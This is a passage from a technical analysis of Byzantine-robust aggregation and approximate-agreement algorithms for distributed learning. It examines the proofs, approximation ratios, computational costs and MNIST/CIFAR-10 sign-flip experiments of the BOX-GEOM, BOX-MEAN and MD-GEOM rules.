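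For box validity, the lower limit in the table comes from a lemma. The abstract of the same paper instead gives $\min\{(n-t)/t, \sqrt d\}$, which would be 9 for ten clients, $t=1$ and a large model. That cannot be right, because the paper also proves that a rule with box validity can guarantee 6.3. The lemma's limit is conservative. In its example, nine honest clients each send a vector with a 1 in a different coordinate and zeros elsewhere, and the Byzantine client sends zero. Every coordinate then contains a single 1, which might come from a Byzantine client, so box validity forces the output to be zero, at distance $1/3$ from the honest mean. The ball's exact radius is 0.105, which gives a ratio of 3.2, while the lemma's rougher estimate gives 2.1.

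For the geometric median, requiring strong validity does not worsen the ratio as long as $t < n/3$. If all honest clients send the same vector $v$, more than half of the vectors in every subset of $n-t$ equal $v$, so every candidate median is $v$ and so is the centre of the ball. When exactly $t$ clients are Byzantine, a server that outputs the centre therefore achieves both strong validity and a ratio of 1, which no rule can do for the mean. Convex validity, however, worsens the ratio even more for the median than for the mean, because it confines the output to the safe area, where the ratio has no upper limit.

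## The hyperbox algorithm step by step

Cambus and colleagues settle for box validity, which requires each coordinate of the result to lie within the range of the honest clients' values for that coordinate. In BOX-GEOM, their hyperbox algorithm for the geometric median, each client computes two axis-parallel boxes. One lies within the honest range, and the other surrounds the candidate medians. The client then takes the centre of their intersection as its new value.

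### One sub-round

In each sub-round, every client goes through these steps:

1. It sends its current vector to all clients by reliable broadcast and receives $m$ vectors, where $n-t \leq m \leq n$.
2. In each coordinate, it sorts the $m$ values and drops the $m-(n-t)$ smallest and the $m-(n-t)$ largest. The ranges of the remaining values form its local trusted box.
3. It computes the geometric median of every subset of $n-t$ received vectors. The smallest box around these medians is its local median box.
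4. It moves to the midpoint of the intersection of the two boxes, and this point is its vector in the next sub-round.

The network is synchronous, so at least $n-t$ honest vectors always arrive. At most the excess over $n-t$ can be Byzantine, so the client drops that many values at each end. If exactly $n-t$ vectors arrive, they are all honest and the client drops nothing.

In the four-client example, the honest vectors are $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(3,3)$, the Byzantine vector is $(-2,-2)$, and $t=1$. A client that receives all four gets the values $-2$, $0$, $2$ and $3$ in each coordinate. It drops $-2$ and $3$, so its trusted box is the square from $(0,0)$ to $(2,2)$. The smallest box around the four candidate medians worked out earlier is the same square. The client moves to the square's centre, $(1,1)$.

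A client that does not receive the Byzantine vector drops no values, so its trusted box is the square from $(0,0)$ to $(3,3)$. It has only one subset of three vectors, so its median box is the single point $(1.58, 1.58)$, which becomes its new vector. The honest values in each coordinate were up to 3 apart before the sub-round and are now about 0.58 apart.

Suppose two honest clients are now at $(1,1)$ and the third is at $(1.58, 1.58)$. The Byzantine client sends $(100,100)$ to the third client only. That client's boxes both run from 1 to 1.58 in each coordinate, so it moves to $(1.29, 1.29)$. The other two stay at $(1,1)$ because the median of the three honest vectors is the point two of them share. The spread halves to 0.29.

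### Why the boxes overlap

Let $k = m-(n-t)$ be the number of values that a client drops at each end. At most $m-(n-f)$ of its $m$ vectors are Byzantine, which is no more than $k$ because $f \leq t$. The $k+1$ smallest values in any coordinate therefore include at least one honest value, so the lower end of the trusted interval is no lower than the smallest honest value. By the same reasoning, the upper end is no higher than the largest honest value. So the local trusted box lies inside the true one, which no client can compute.

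The two boxes overlap because their intervals overlap in every coordinate. Suppose the trusted interval in one coordinate runs from $a$ to $b$. Among the $n-t$ vectors with the smallest values in this coordinate, the largest value is $b$. Their geometric median lies in their convex hull, so its coordinate is at most $b$. Similarly, the geometric median of the $n-t$ vectors with the largest values has a coordinate of at least $a$. The median interval contains both of these coordinates, so it cannot lie entirely above $b$ or entirely below $a$, and must overlap the trusted interval.

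This argument needs only $t < n/2$. The stricter limit of one third comes from reliable broadcast, as Cambus and Melnyk point out for the version of the algorithm that uses means. Without reliable broadcast, a Byzantine client could send a different vector to every honest client, which would create many more candidates than the $n$ vectors of a single sub-round allow.

The trusted box protects against single-coordinate attacks, to which the geometric median alone is vulnerable. In the earlier ten-client example, one huge value moves the plain geometric median by about $105\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise in each coordinate. BOX-GEOM drops this value when it forms the trusted interval. The overlap then runs roughly from the honest median to the largest honest value, and its midpoint is on average about $0.7\sigma$ from the honest median.

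The median box is necessary because the trusted box does not depend on how many clients hold each value. Suppose the Byzantine client stays silent, eight honest clients hold 0 and the ninth holds 1. The trusted interval runs from 0 to 1, with midpoint 0.5, but the only candidate median is 0, so BOX-GEOM returns 0. The example also contradicts the claim by Cambus and colleagues, in the work on centroids, that box validity alone limits the approximation ratio for the mean. The only candidate mean is $1/9$, so the ball around the candidates has radius zero, yet box validity allows an output of 0.5.

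### The case that defeats MD-GEOM

In the attack that makes MD-GEOM loop forever, with ten clients and $t=2$, a client that holds $v_1$ receives five copies of $v_1$ and four of $v_2$. Under BOX-GEOM, this client drops the smallest and largest value in each coordinate, which leaves at least one value from each vector. Its trusted box therefore has $v_1$ and $v_2$ at opposite corners.

The client then computes the medians of all subsets of eight vectors. If it leaves out a copy of $v_2$, five of the eight vectors equal $v_1$, so the median is $v_1$. If it leaves out a copy of $v_1$, the vectors are tied four to four. Suppose clients resolve such ties at the midpoint. The median box then stretches from $v_1$ to the midpoint, and the client moves a quarter of the way towards $v_2$. Clients that hold $v_2$ move a quarter of the way towards $v_1$, so the gap halves. If the attack continues for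 ten sub-rounds, the gap shrinks to less than a thousandth of its original size.

Clients need not break the tie at the midpoint, but they must all break it in the same way. If they all choose the point a fraction $s$ of the way from $v_1$ to $v_2$, the two groups move to fractions $s/2$ and $(1+s)/2$ of the way, so the gap between them still halves. If each client instead breaks ties in favour of its own vector, its median box is that single vector and no client moves.

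This matters for programmers who use Weiszfeld's method. In a four-to-four tie, each step returns the point it started from if that point lies strictly between $v_1$ and $v_2$, so the starting point decides the result. Starting from the subset's mean gives the midpoint, but starting next to the client's own vector, a natural way to save steps, makes the algorithm loop forever again.

### A gap in the convergence proof

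Cambus and colleagues set out to prove that every sub-round at least halves the largest spread of honest values in any coordinate. Their argument uses the fact that if two intervals share a point and lie inside a third interval of length $L$, their midpoints are at most $L/2$ apart.

Local trusted intervals always share a point. There are at least $2t+1$ honest values, and each client drops at most $t$ values at either end, so every client's interval contains the middle honest values. The midpoints of any two clients' trusted boxes therefore differ by at most half the honest range in each coordinate. The printed proof establishes only this bound. But clients move to the midpoint of the overlap between the trusted box and the median box, and two clients' overlaps need not share a point.

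A check with four clients, $t=1$ and 14 parameters confirms that the halving step can fail. The honest vectors are

$$(0;\,0,\dots,0), \qquad (1;\,0.5,\dots,0.5), \qquad (1;\,-0.5,\dots,-0.5)$$

where the entry before the semicolon is the first coordinate and the other 13 follow. The spread is 1 in every coordinate. The Byzantine client sends $(10;\,0,\dots,0)$ to some honest clients and nothing to the others.

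The angle at the first honest vector between the other two is about 122 degrees. Because this is more than 120 degrees, the first vector is the geometric median of the three. A client that does not receive the Byzantine vector moves to that median. For a client that does receive it, the sorted values in the first coordinate are 0, 1, 1 and 10, and dropping the smallest and largest leaves only 1.

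| First coordinate | Client receives all four vectors | Client misses the Byzantine vector |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted interval | only 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Median interval | 0 to 2.04 | only 0 |
| New value | 1 | 0 |

In the other 13 coordinates, both clients move to 0. The largest spread in any coordinate is still 1, so the sub-round has not reduced it. The failure is milder with fewer coordinates. For honest vectors of the same form, the spread falls to 0.58 with five coordinates and to exactly one half with four.

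None of this proves that BOX-GEOM fails to converge. The sub-round in the example reduced the largest Euclidean distance between honest vectors from 3.61 to at most 1. The honest vectors now differ only in the first coordinate, and the next sub-round at least halves that difference, whatever the Byzantine client sends. With more clients, an attacker might cause longer delays, which the published proof does not rule out.

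Cambus and colleagues' proof for the coordinate-wise median contains the missing step. It shows that all clients' median boxes contain the honest coordinate-wise median, and that each client's median box lies inside its trusted box. The overlaps are therefore the median boxes themselves, which all share a point, so the halving argument works. The argument needs both properties. If exactly $t$ clients are Byzantine, BOX-GEOM's median boxes also share a point, the honest geometric median, but in the 14-parameter example this point lies outside one client's trusted box.

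A small change to BOX-GEOM also closes the gap. Clients can use both boxes in the first sub-round and only the trusted box afterwards. After the first sub-round, every honest vector lies inside both the original trusted box and the original median box. Later local trusted boxes lie between honest values, so the vectors never leave this region, and each later sub-round halves the spread by the part of the printed proof that holds. From the second sub-round on, the clients are agreeing on each coordinate separately. Melnyk (2026), in *Faster Convergence of Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Smallest Enclosing Balls*, notes that coordinate-wise agreement has the best possible contraction rate of one half and tolerates as many Byzantine clients as any method can.

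The number of sub-rounds needs a correction too. Cambus and Melnyk stop after $\log_2(E/\varepsilon)$ halvings, where $E$ is the longest edge of the trusted box. This brings the honest values within $\varepsilon$ of each other in every coordinate, but two vectors that differ by $\varepsilon$ in each of a million coordinates are $1{,}000\,\varepsilon$ apart in Euclidean distance. Clients may need up to ten more sub-rounds to bring that distance within $\varepsilon$.

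### How far the output can be from the honest median

Suppose exactly $t$ clients are Byzantine, so that the honest median $\mu^*$ is one of the candidates. Any two candidates are at most $2r_{\text{cov}}$ apart, since they lie in a ball of radius $r_{\text{cov}}$. No edge of the box around them can therefore be longer than $2r_{\text{cov}}$. Both $\mu^*$ and the output $y$ lie in this box, so they differ by at most that much in each coordinate, and

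$$\lVert y - \mu^* \rVert \leq \sqrt{d\,(2r_{\text{cov}})^2} = 2\sqrt d\; r_{\text{cov}}$$

This is the $2\sqrt d$ ratio that Cambus and colleagues prove. It holds after any number of sub-rounds, because honest vectors stay in the original median box once they enter it.

For a million parameters, the guarantee is a ratio of 2,000, which is practically worthless. But ten vectors cannot spread out in a million independent directions. In their work on centroids, Cambus and colleagues use this to prove a ratio of $2\sqrt{\min\{n,d\}}$ for means, by counting how many faces of the box each candidate mean touches.

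A shorter derivation works for geometric medians as well. All candidates lie in the convex hull of the $n$ vectors, and hence in a flat space with at most $q = \min\{n-1, d\}$ dimensions. Let $e_k$ be the unit vector along coordinate axis $k$, and let $P$ project vectors onto the directions of that flat space. Moving within the space changes coordinate $k$ by at most $\lVert P e_k \rVert$ times the distance moved, so edge $k$ of the median box has length at most $2r_{\text{cov}}\lVert P e_k \rVert$. The squared lengths $\lVert P e_k \rVert^2$ add up to the dimension of the space, which gives

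$$(\text{diagonal})^2 \leq 4r_{\text{cov}}^2 \sum_{k=1}^{d} \lVert P e_k \rVert^2 \leq 4q\,r_{\text{cov}}^2$$

The ratio is therefore at most $2\sqrt{\min\{n-1,d\}}$. For ten clients this is 6, however many parameters the model has.

When Cambus and colleagues compare rules for ten clients, they quote a ratio of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ for BOX-GEOM without deriving it. Replacing $d$ by $n$ in their own bound would give $2\sqrt{10} \approx 6.32$, twice as much. The centre of the median box does have a ratio close to the one they quote. It is at most half a diagonal from any candidate, which gives a ratio of 3 for ten clients. But BOX-GEOM may output a different point, because the trusted box can cut into the median box unevenly. In the four-client example, if the Byzantine client sends a copy of $(3,3)$, the median box runs from 1.58 to 3 in each coordinate and the trusted box from 2 to 3.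 The output is $(2.5, 2.5)$, while the centre of the median box is $(2.29, 2.29)$. The safe figure for BOX-GEOM is therefore 6, compared with 2 for a server that uses MD-GEOM.

All of these bounds assume that the honest median lies in the median box. This assumption fails in the earlier trapezium example, which has no Byzantine clients, but BOX-GEOM still returns $(0,1)$, only 0.25 from the honest median.

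Milentijević and Schmid (2026), in *Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity*, solve a similar problem in an algorithm that uses balls instead of boxes. They consider all subsets of at least $n-t$ vectors instead of exactly $n-t$. The same change would work for BOX-GEOM if the ratio's radius also covers the additional medians. The set of all honest vectors is then always one of the subsets, so the honest median is always a candidate. With ten clients and $t=2$, each client would compute 56 medians instead of 45.

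### The version for means

BOX-MEAN, which Cambus and Melnyk proposed before BOX-GEOM, uses the mean of each subset of $n-t$ vectors instead of the geometric median. A client can find the range of these means in each coordinate by sorting the values, without going through the subsets, because the smallest subset mean is the average of the $n-t$ smallest values and the largest is the average of the $n-t$ largest.

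If all $n$ vectors arrive and the trusted box does not cut off part of the mean box, the $t$ smallest and the $t$ largest values count half as much as the others in the output, because each appears in only one of the two averages. The trimmed mean of El-Mhamdi and colleagues gives these values no weight. Halving the weight of a huge value offers little protection by itself, so BOX-MEAN relies on the trusted box to limit the effect of extreme vectors.

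The next table shows what a client in the four-client example computes after one sub-round, depending on what it receives from the Byzantine client. The two coordinates of the output are always equal, so the table lists one number. The last column is for the coordinate-wise version described below.

| Byzantine vector | BOX-GEOM | BOX-MEAN | Coordinate-wise version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.58 | 1.67 | 2 |
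| (−2, −2) | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| (−200, −200) | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| (3, 3) | 2.5 | 2.33 | 2.5 |

The first row also gives each rule's target, because without a Byzantine vector all three return the exact median or mean of the honest vectors. Enlarging the flipped vector a hundredfold doesn't change any rule's output. When the attacker copies the vector $(3,3)$, the plain geometric median of all four vectors moves to that point, while BOX-GEOM moves only to $(2.5, 2.5)$.

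Cambus and Melnyk prove convergence with the same inequality about trusted boxes, so their proof has the same gap. For means, the halving step fails even with a single parameter. Suppose $n=10$ and $t=2$, with one honest client holding 0 and seven holding 1. One Byzantine client sends 100 to client A only, and the other sends −100 to client B only. Client A drops 0 and 100, which leaves only the value 1, so it moves to 1. Client B's trusted interval runs from 0 to 1, but the average of its eight largest values is $7/8$, so it moves to the midpoint between 0 and $7/8$, which is 0.4375. The spread falls from 1 to 0.5625, which is slightly more than half its original size.

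BOX-MEAN nevertheless converges. The honest mean lies in every client's mean interval. It can fall outside a client's trusted interval, but only by a limited amount, because at most $t$ of the honest values lie beyond either end of that interval. The distance is at most a share $t/(n-t)$ of the honest range, so two clients' overlaps can miss each other by no more than that. Their midpoints are then at most

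$$\frac12\left(1 + \frac{t}{n-t}\right) = \frac{n}{2(n-t)}$$

of the honest range apart. This factor is 0.625 for ten clients with $t=2$, and it is below three quarters whenever $t < n/3$. Ten sub-rounds then guarantee a spread of less than one per cent of the original, instead of the tenth of a per cent that halving would give. The same argument does not help BOX-GEOM. The honest median can miss a trusted interval by the whole honest range, as it does in the 14-parameter example.

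Cambus and Melnyk prove a ratio of $2\sqrt d$ for BOX-MEAN and observe that the trimmed mean has the same guarantee because it always lies in both boxes. The ratio is therefore no reason to prefer BOX-MEAN to the trimmed mean, which takes just as little computation.

They also describe an asynchronous BOX-MEAN, in which each client waits for $n-t$ vectors, drops $t$ values at each end, and builds the mean box from subsets of $n-2t$ vectors. The ratio doubles to $4\sqrt d$. This version does not always converge. With four clients and $t=1$, each client keeps only the middle of three values, so an attacker who controls the delays can keep the clients from ever converging. Abraham and colleagues added witnesses to their algorithm because of the same problem.

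Melnyk uses a stronger exchange called Gather, which guarantees that all honest clients have at least $n-t$ vectors in common. With Gather, any two trusted intervals in the asynchronous BOX-MEAN would share a point, because dropping $t$ values at each end still leaves at least one common value from the $n-t$ common vectors.

### The version for coordinate-wise medians

A third version builds its median box from the coordinate-wise medians of all subsets of $n-t$ vectors. Cambus and colleagues prove that for $t < n/3$ this box lies inside the trusted box. A subset of $n-t$ vectors has at least $2t+1$ members, so at least $t$ of them lie on each side of its median in every coordinate. Dropping up to $t$ values at each end therefore cannot remove the median. This lets peers skip the trusted box and move to the centre of the median box. A server can use the algorithm for any $t < n/2$, but then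 it needs both boxes.

Sorting is also enough here, because the lowest subset median in a coordinate is the median of the $n-t$ smallest values. Suppose there are ten clients and every vector arrives. With $t=1$, the median of the nine smallest values is the fifth smallest value, and the median of the nine largest is the sixth smallest. Their midpoint is the ordinary median of all ten values, so the box construction doesn't change the result. With $t=2$, the output is the average of the four middle values.

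The shorter bound for BOX-GEOM does not apply to this version, because a coordinate-wise median can lie outside the convex hull of the vectors, so the candidates may spread out in far more than $n-1$ directions. The output is the centre of the median box, which gives a ratio of $\sqrt d$ after one sub-round, or 1,000 for a million parameters. But this version has a sound proof of halving and needs very little computation.

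### The cost of the subset medians

BOX-GEOM is the only one of the three that cannot rely on sorting. A coordinate of a geometric median depends on all the other coordinates, so the $n-t$ vectors with the smallest values in one coordinate do not necessarily have the lowest median there. A client has to compute the median of every subset. If all $n$ vectors arrive, there are $\binom{n}{t}$ subsets:

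| Clients | t | Geometric medians per sub-round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 2 | 45 |
| 10 | 3 | 120 |
| 30 | 9 | 14,307,150 |

Five steps of Weiszfeld's method on eight vectors take about 200 arithmetic operations per parameter. For ten clients and $t=2$, the 45 medians take about 9,000 operations per parameter, over 20 times as many as computing a gradient on a batch of 64 examples. Recomputing the medians in each of ten sub-rounds would bring the total to 90,000. Using the median box only in the first sub-round, as suggested above to close the gap in the proof, would avoid 90% of this work.

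Clients can save about as much again by running Weiszfeld's method on inner products. Every estimate is a weighted average of the received vectors, so its distances to them can be computed from the inner products between those vectors. A client computes the inner products once and then updates only the weights at each step. It combines the long vectors only once per subset, at the end. This reduces the 9,000 operations to about 900.

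Neither shortcut reduces the number of subsets. With 30 clients and $t=9$, running five Weiszfeld steps for each subset takes about 7.5 billion operations per parameter. For a model with a million parameters, a processor that performs ten trillion operations per second would need over twelve minutes for one sub-round, or more than a minute using the inner products. BOX-MEAN and the coordinate-wise version only have to sort 30 numbers per parameter. BOX-GEOM is therefore practical only for small groups or very small $t$.

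## Experiments with sign-flip attacks

BOX-GEOM is fast enough for ten clients, the group size Cambus and colleagues used in three experimental studies in 2025. Two of the studies compare median-based rules with mean-based rules, one using the geometric median and the other the coordinate-wise median. The third, on centroids, tests only mean-based rules and always uses a server.

### Datasets, splits and attack

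Most of the experiments use MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Cambus and colleagues used a version with 42,000 images and kept a tenth for testing, which leaves 3,780 training images per client. The model is a small network with three fully connected layers. For a harder task, they trained CifarNet, a medium-sized image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories.

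They divided the training images among the clients in three ways:

- Uniform: every client draws from the same mixture of digits.
- Mild: for each digit, eight clients get 10 per cent of the images, one gets 5 per cent and one gets 15 per cent.
- Two-class: each client gets two of the 20 pieces described earlier, so it has images of about two digits.

The mild split is close to uniform. A client usually has about 378 images of a given digit, but sometimes has about 189 or 567.

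The experiments use one, two or (in the centroid study) three Byzantine clients. Each only flips the sign of its gradient, then sends it to the server or, in peer-to-peer training, sends the same flipped gradient to all other clients. With a server, all clients start each iteration from the same model, whereas in peer-to-peer training each client keeps its own model and the clients agree only on gradients, in $\log \tau$ sub-rounds.

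The MNIST runs end before the network is fully trained. The best gradient-based runs reach about 91 per cent accuracy, but the same kind of network exceeded 97 per cent in the centroid study when clients averaged parameters without an attack. The reported accuracies therefore partly measure how fast a model learns, and slower training can lower them even if it would not reduce the accuracy of a fully trained model.

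### Accuracy on MNIST

The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Fails" means that training did not converge. The median is the geometric median in the first group of rows and the coordinate-wise median in the second.

| Study and setting | f | MD-MEAN | BOX-MEAN | MD with median | BOX with median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Geometric median** | | | | | |
| Server, uniform or mild | 1 | over 91 | over 91 | over 91 | over 91 |
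| Server, two-class | 2 | fails | 57 | highest, but unstable | 57 |
| Peers, mild | 1 | fails | fails | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| Peers, mild | 2 | fails | fails | 65, unstable | 62 |
| Peers, two-class | not stated | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| **Coordinate-wise median** | | | | | |
| Server, uniform | 1 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Server, mild | 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Server, two-class | 1 | 80 | about 90 | fails | fails |
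| Peers, uniform | 1 | fails | fails | 77 | unstable |
| Peers, mild | 1 | fails | fails | 74 | unstable |
| Peers, two-class | 1 | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| **Centroid** | | | | | |
| Server, uniform | 1 to 3 | over 90 | over 90 | | |
| Server, two-class | 1 | 82 | 76 | | |
| Server, two-class | 2 | unstable | 57 | | |
| Server, two-class | 3 | fails | fails | | |

With a server and similar data, the choice between mean and median makes no visible difference. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which one plain flip among ten similar gradients shortens the mean by only a fifth. On the mild split in the centroid study, accuracy was about two points lower with two or three Byzantine clients. With three, MD-MEAN's accuracy jumped by up to seven points between iterations 220 and 270, while BOX-MEAN's was steadier.

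The results on CIFAR-10, again with a server, are similar. In the geometric-median study, the four MD and BOX rules all exceeded 67 per cent accuracy, while Multi-Krum reached 64 per cent and Krum 55. In the coordinate-wise study, the median-based rules reached 65 per cent, slightly below the 67 per cent of the mean-based rules.

Krum and Multi-Krum did well on uniform and mild MNIST data, but their accuracy stayed below 50 per cent on two-class data with one Byzantine client. With two Byzantine clients, they reached 30 and 39 per cent respectively. Cambus and colleagues explain that these rules use too few vectors. Krum outputs one client's gradient, which on two-class data is computed from images of only about two digits. Multi-Krum averaged three gradients in these experiments, so each update covered at most about six digits.

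They also attribute MD-GEOM's lead on two-class data to its approximation ratio of 2, compared with the 3.16 they quote for BOX-GEOM and an unbounded ratio for Krum. The mean-based rules do not fit this pattern. MD-MEAN failed despite its ratio of 2 for the mean, while BOX-MEAN reached 57 per cent with a weaker guarantee. Krum's unbounded ratio also comes from a case in which Byzantine clients stay silent, whereas in these experiments they always sent something.

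### Two-class data and the luck of the draw

BOX-MEAN reached 76 per cent accuracy in the centroid study and about 90 per cent in the coordinate-wise study. Both studies trained a three-layer network on two-class MNIST data, using a server and ten clients, one of them Byzantine. Cambus and colleagues do not comment on the difference.

The random assignment of the pieces could explain this. Suppose one piece of the 7s goes to an honest client and the other to the Byzantine client. The honest client's gradient would strengthen the model's prediction of a 7, while the flipped gradient and the gradients of clients without any 7s would weaken it. The honest client's values for the parameters that control this prediction are therefore the most extreme on one side, and BOX-MEAN with $t=1$ drops them when it forms the trusted box. The model then hardly learns to recognise a 7.

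The Byzantine client gets pieces of two different digits in 18 out of 19 draws. If the model learns neither digit, its accuracy cannot be much above 80 per cent, which fits the reported 76. If both pieces are of the same digit, the limit is about 90 per cent. Because the pieces don't line up exactly with the digits, a third client sometimes has a few images of an affected digit, which may be enough for the model to learn it. A result of 90 per cent is therefore possible, but only with a favourable draw.

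A higher $t$ makes this problem worse. With $t=2$, BOX-MEAN drops the two highest and two lowest values. Only two or three clients have images of any given digit, so the rule can discard most of the information about that digit even if all of those clients are honest. This may be why accuracy falls to 57 per cent. The coordinate-wise median has the same problem even at $t=1$, because about eight of the ten clients have no images of a given digit, and they determine the median.

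None of the three studies reports repeated runs or error bars. If one random draw can change accuracy by 14 points, rankings on two-class data mean little without repetition. MD-MEAN's results in the two studies are closer, at 82 and 80 per cent, but two runs are too few to show how much its accuracy varies. Even with similar data, some differences are too small to interpret. Without a server, BOX-GEOM leads MD-GEOM by one point, or 42 of the 4,200 test images, but at 78 per cent accuracy the choice of test images alone gives a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way.

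### Results that the rules' definitions do not explain

Some results from the centroid study are hard to reconcile with the algorithms. MD-MEAN is the robust rule mentioned earlier that failed when a single client flipped its parameters on uniform data. With $t=1$, it should select the nine honest vectors and return exactly their mean, as if there were no attack. BOX-MEAN's accuracy also fell clearly, although its output should stay within the range of the honest values in every coordinate.

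The centroid study also tested a rule that outputs the centre of the smallest ball around the candidate means. On uniform data without an attack, this rule took 40,000 iterations to exceed 77 per cent, far longer than the other rules took to exceed 90 per cent under attack. This centre is a weighted average of the candidate means, each of which gives every client a weight of at most $1/(n-t)$. If $t \leq 3$, no client has a weight above one seventh in the output. Averaging ten similar gradients this way should train a model almost as fast as the plain mean.

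A third oddity is that the largest distance between honest gradients went to zero as training failed with BOX-MEAN on two-class data with three Byzantine clients. For a network of this kind, part of the gradient is the difference between the model's probabilities for each digit and the digits in the client's batch. Clients with different digits should therefore have different gradients, unless the model has learned to tell their digits apart. Equal gradients from a failed model suggest a numerical problem, such as probabilities so close to zero that the software cuts them off and no gradient remains.

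Each of these results may have a harmless explanation, but together they suggest there could well be a programming error. The comparisons between rules in the other two studies also deserve some caution, because their experiments have nearly the same design.

### Mean-based rules fail without a server

Without a server, MD-MEAN and BOX-MEAN failed in every reported setting, even on uniform data with one Byzantine client. Rules based on the geometric median still reached about 78 per cent on the mild split, 13 points lower than with a server. Cambus and colleagues present this ability to learn without a server as the median's main practical advantage.

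They also state in their introduction that BOX-GEOM achieves over 78 per cent "in all settings" with one Byzantine client among ten. This is true of MNIST on the mild split, with or without a server, but not of CIFAR-10, where no rule exceeded 70 per cent. It would also be surprising on two-class data without a server, where they report that both mean-based and median-based rules fail. With two Byzantine clients, BOX-GEOM's accuracy was 62 per cent without a server and 57 per cent on two-class data with a server.

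Weak protection within a single step does not explain why the mean-based rules failed. In their 2026 work on validity conditions, Cambus and colleagues prove that MD-MEAN's output lies within $1 + 2t/(n-t)$ radii of the centre of the smallest ball around the honest vectors. For ten clients and $t=1$, this is 1.22 radii, compared with 1.006 for the geometric median. A server that used MD-MEAN against the same attack still trained a good model.

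Cambus and colleagues explain this differently. They observed that after iteration 100 some clients' models learned well and others did not. They think the clients agree on vectors that do not suit some of the models, which then get worse and produce worse gradients, compounding the problem.

### Testing the explanation

This explanation requires the clients' models to differ, but the attack cannot cause this. Byzantine clients send the same flipped gradient to everyone, and the network delivers every message on time. All honest clients therefore receive the same ten vectors, apply the same rule and get the same result $y$ in the first sub-round. At least $n-t$ clients then hold $y$, so all four rules return $y$ in the next sub-round and in every later one.

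If all clients also start from the same parameters, their models remain identical. Training without a server is then the same computation as training with one, and every rule should reach the same accuracy in both. MD-MEAN should therefore have reached over 91 per cent on the mild split without a server, but it failed, so the peer-to-peer experiments must differ from the server experiments in some other way.

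If some messages did get lost, two clients running MD-MEAN could select sets that differ in one vector. Their means would then differ by a ninth of the distance between the two swapped vectors. The learning rate of 0.01 reduces the effect on the models, and later sub-rounds reduce the difference itself. Over 1,000 iterations, the two models would move apart by at most about two per cent of the distance between the swapped vectors. In the first iteration, $\log\tau$ is zero, so clients may use their own gradients without any exchange, but this adds only about one per cent. Such a small gap could hardly make one model learn well and another badly.

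A more likely cause is that the models start out different. Cambus and colleagues write that each client creates its model once at the beginning, and they do not mention a shared random seed. TensorFlow, the software they used, gives each new network its own random parameters unless the programmer prevents it. With a server this doesn't matter, because every client copies the server's model at the start of each iteration. Without a server, all clients add the same update to different starting points, so the difference between any two models never changes. The models are therefore far apart from the first iteration, whereas the word "drift" suggests that they separate over time.

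Two networks with different random parameters use their inner units for different features, so a gradient computed on one is of little use to the other. It has some use, because all the networks have the same inputs and the same outputs for the ten digits. In an average of ten gradients, a client's own gradient has a weight of only one tenth. If the other nine were useless to it, its model would learn about eight times more slowly than with a server, where one flip in ten leaves 80 per cent of the gradient. Slower learning could explain why even the median-based rules reached only 78 per cent.

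Different starting points would also make the sign flip more harmful. With a server, the Byzantine client computes its gradient on the shared model, which the honest clients keep improving, so the gradient it flips keeps shrinking. A Byzantine client with its own model receives updates that contain its own gradient with the wrong sign. These updates push its model towards a higher loss, which tends to make its gradient larger, so the flipped gradient can grow even if the attacker doesn't scale it up.

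MD-MEAN with $t=1$ can exclude one unusually long gradient. If it excludes the Byzantine client's, it still averages in the gradients of honest clients whose models are performing badly, and these may also be long. One such gradient can push all the other models in a direction that is irrelevant to them. In a geometric median, it pulls no harder than any other vector. This would explain why the mean-based rules failed and why some models learned while others did not. It is a conjecture, though, because Cambus and colleagues do not report the two runs that would test it, one from a shared starting point and one without an attack.

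This conjecture does not explain one result in the coordinate-wise study. If all ten vectors arrive and $t=1$, the BOX rule returns the midpoint of the two middle values in each coordinate. The MD rule removes one vector and takes the median of the remaining nine, which is always one of those same two middle values, so the two rules give almost the same output. Both reached 91 per cent on uniform data with a server, but without one the MD rule reached 77 per cent and the BOX rule did not settle. The difference may be another case of large variation between single runs.

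### Methods that synchronise the models

The original peer-to-peer version of MD-MEAN avoids the problem of different starting points by using a shared random seed and an agreement step on the parameters. El-Mhamdi and colleagues used it to train ResNet-18, a larger image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with seven clients. The network's accuracy followed the same course as with plain averaging. They describe no attack in this experiment, so it shows only that peers can train normally with MD-MEAN if something keeps their models close to each other.

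Other methods also exchange parameters. In *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead*, Farhadkhani, Hoang and colleagues start from the standard form of peer-to-peer training without attackers, in which each client takes a step with its own gradient and then averages its model with those it receives. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (2019) replaces the single server with several, some of which may be Byzantine, and uses a median to bring the honest servers' parameters closer together.

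The failure of MD-MEAN and BOX-MEAN in the experiments by Cambus and colleagues is therefore weak evidence against averaging itself, because the experiments removed the server and the synchronisation of the models at the same time. Cambus and colleagues found that median-based rules cope better when nothing synchronises the models and the data are uniform or nearly uniform.

### MD-GEOM and the agreement step

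MD-GEOM trained a usable model even though its agreement step is not guaranteed to converge. Cambus and colleagues conclude from this result, and from the coordinate-wise study, that convergence of the agreement step does not influence convergence of the model. The experiments do not support this conclusion, because they never trigger the endless loop that can prevent agreement. The attackers send their flipped gradients to every client, so the honest clients agree exactly after one sub-round.

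A small change to the attack could start the loop. Suppose there are ten clients, two of them Byzantine, and each Byzantine client sends its flipped gradient to a different half of the eight honest clients. Within each half, the four clients receive the same nine vectors and compute the same median. The two halves get different medians, $v_1$ and $v_2$, unless the flipped gradients stand out enough for MD-GEOM to exclude both. The Byzantine clients receive every honest gradient, so they can then compute both medians and keep the loop going as in the earlier example.

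On similar data, the gap between $v_1$ and $v_2$ would be small, perhaps an eighth of the distance between two gradients. But further sub-rounds would not shrink it, and the attackers could try to push in the same direction in every iteration. With a learning rate of 0.01, the two groups of models could then be further apart after 1,000 iterations than two gradients are. Under a rule whose agreement step converges, they could be only a few per cent of that distance apart. It is unknown whether such a gap would harm training. Cambus and colleagues suggest testing MD-GEOM against attackers who use information from several iterations, but attackers who choose their recipients within a single iteration would already be a harder test than the plain flip.

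## What robust rules lose when clients hold different data

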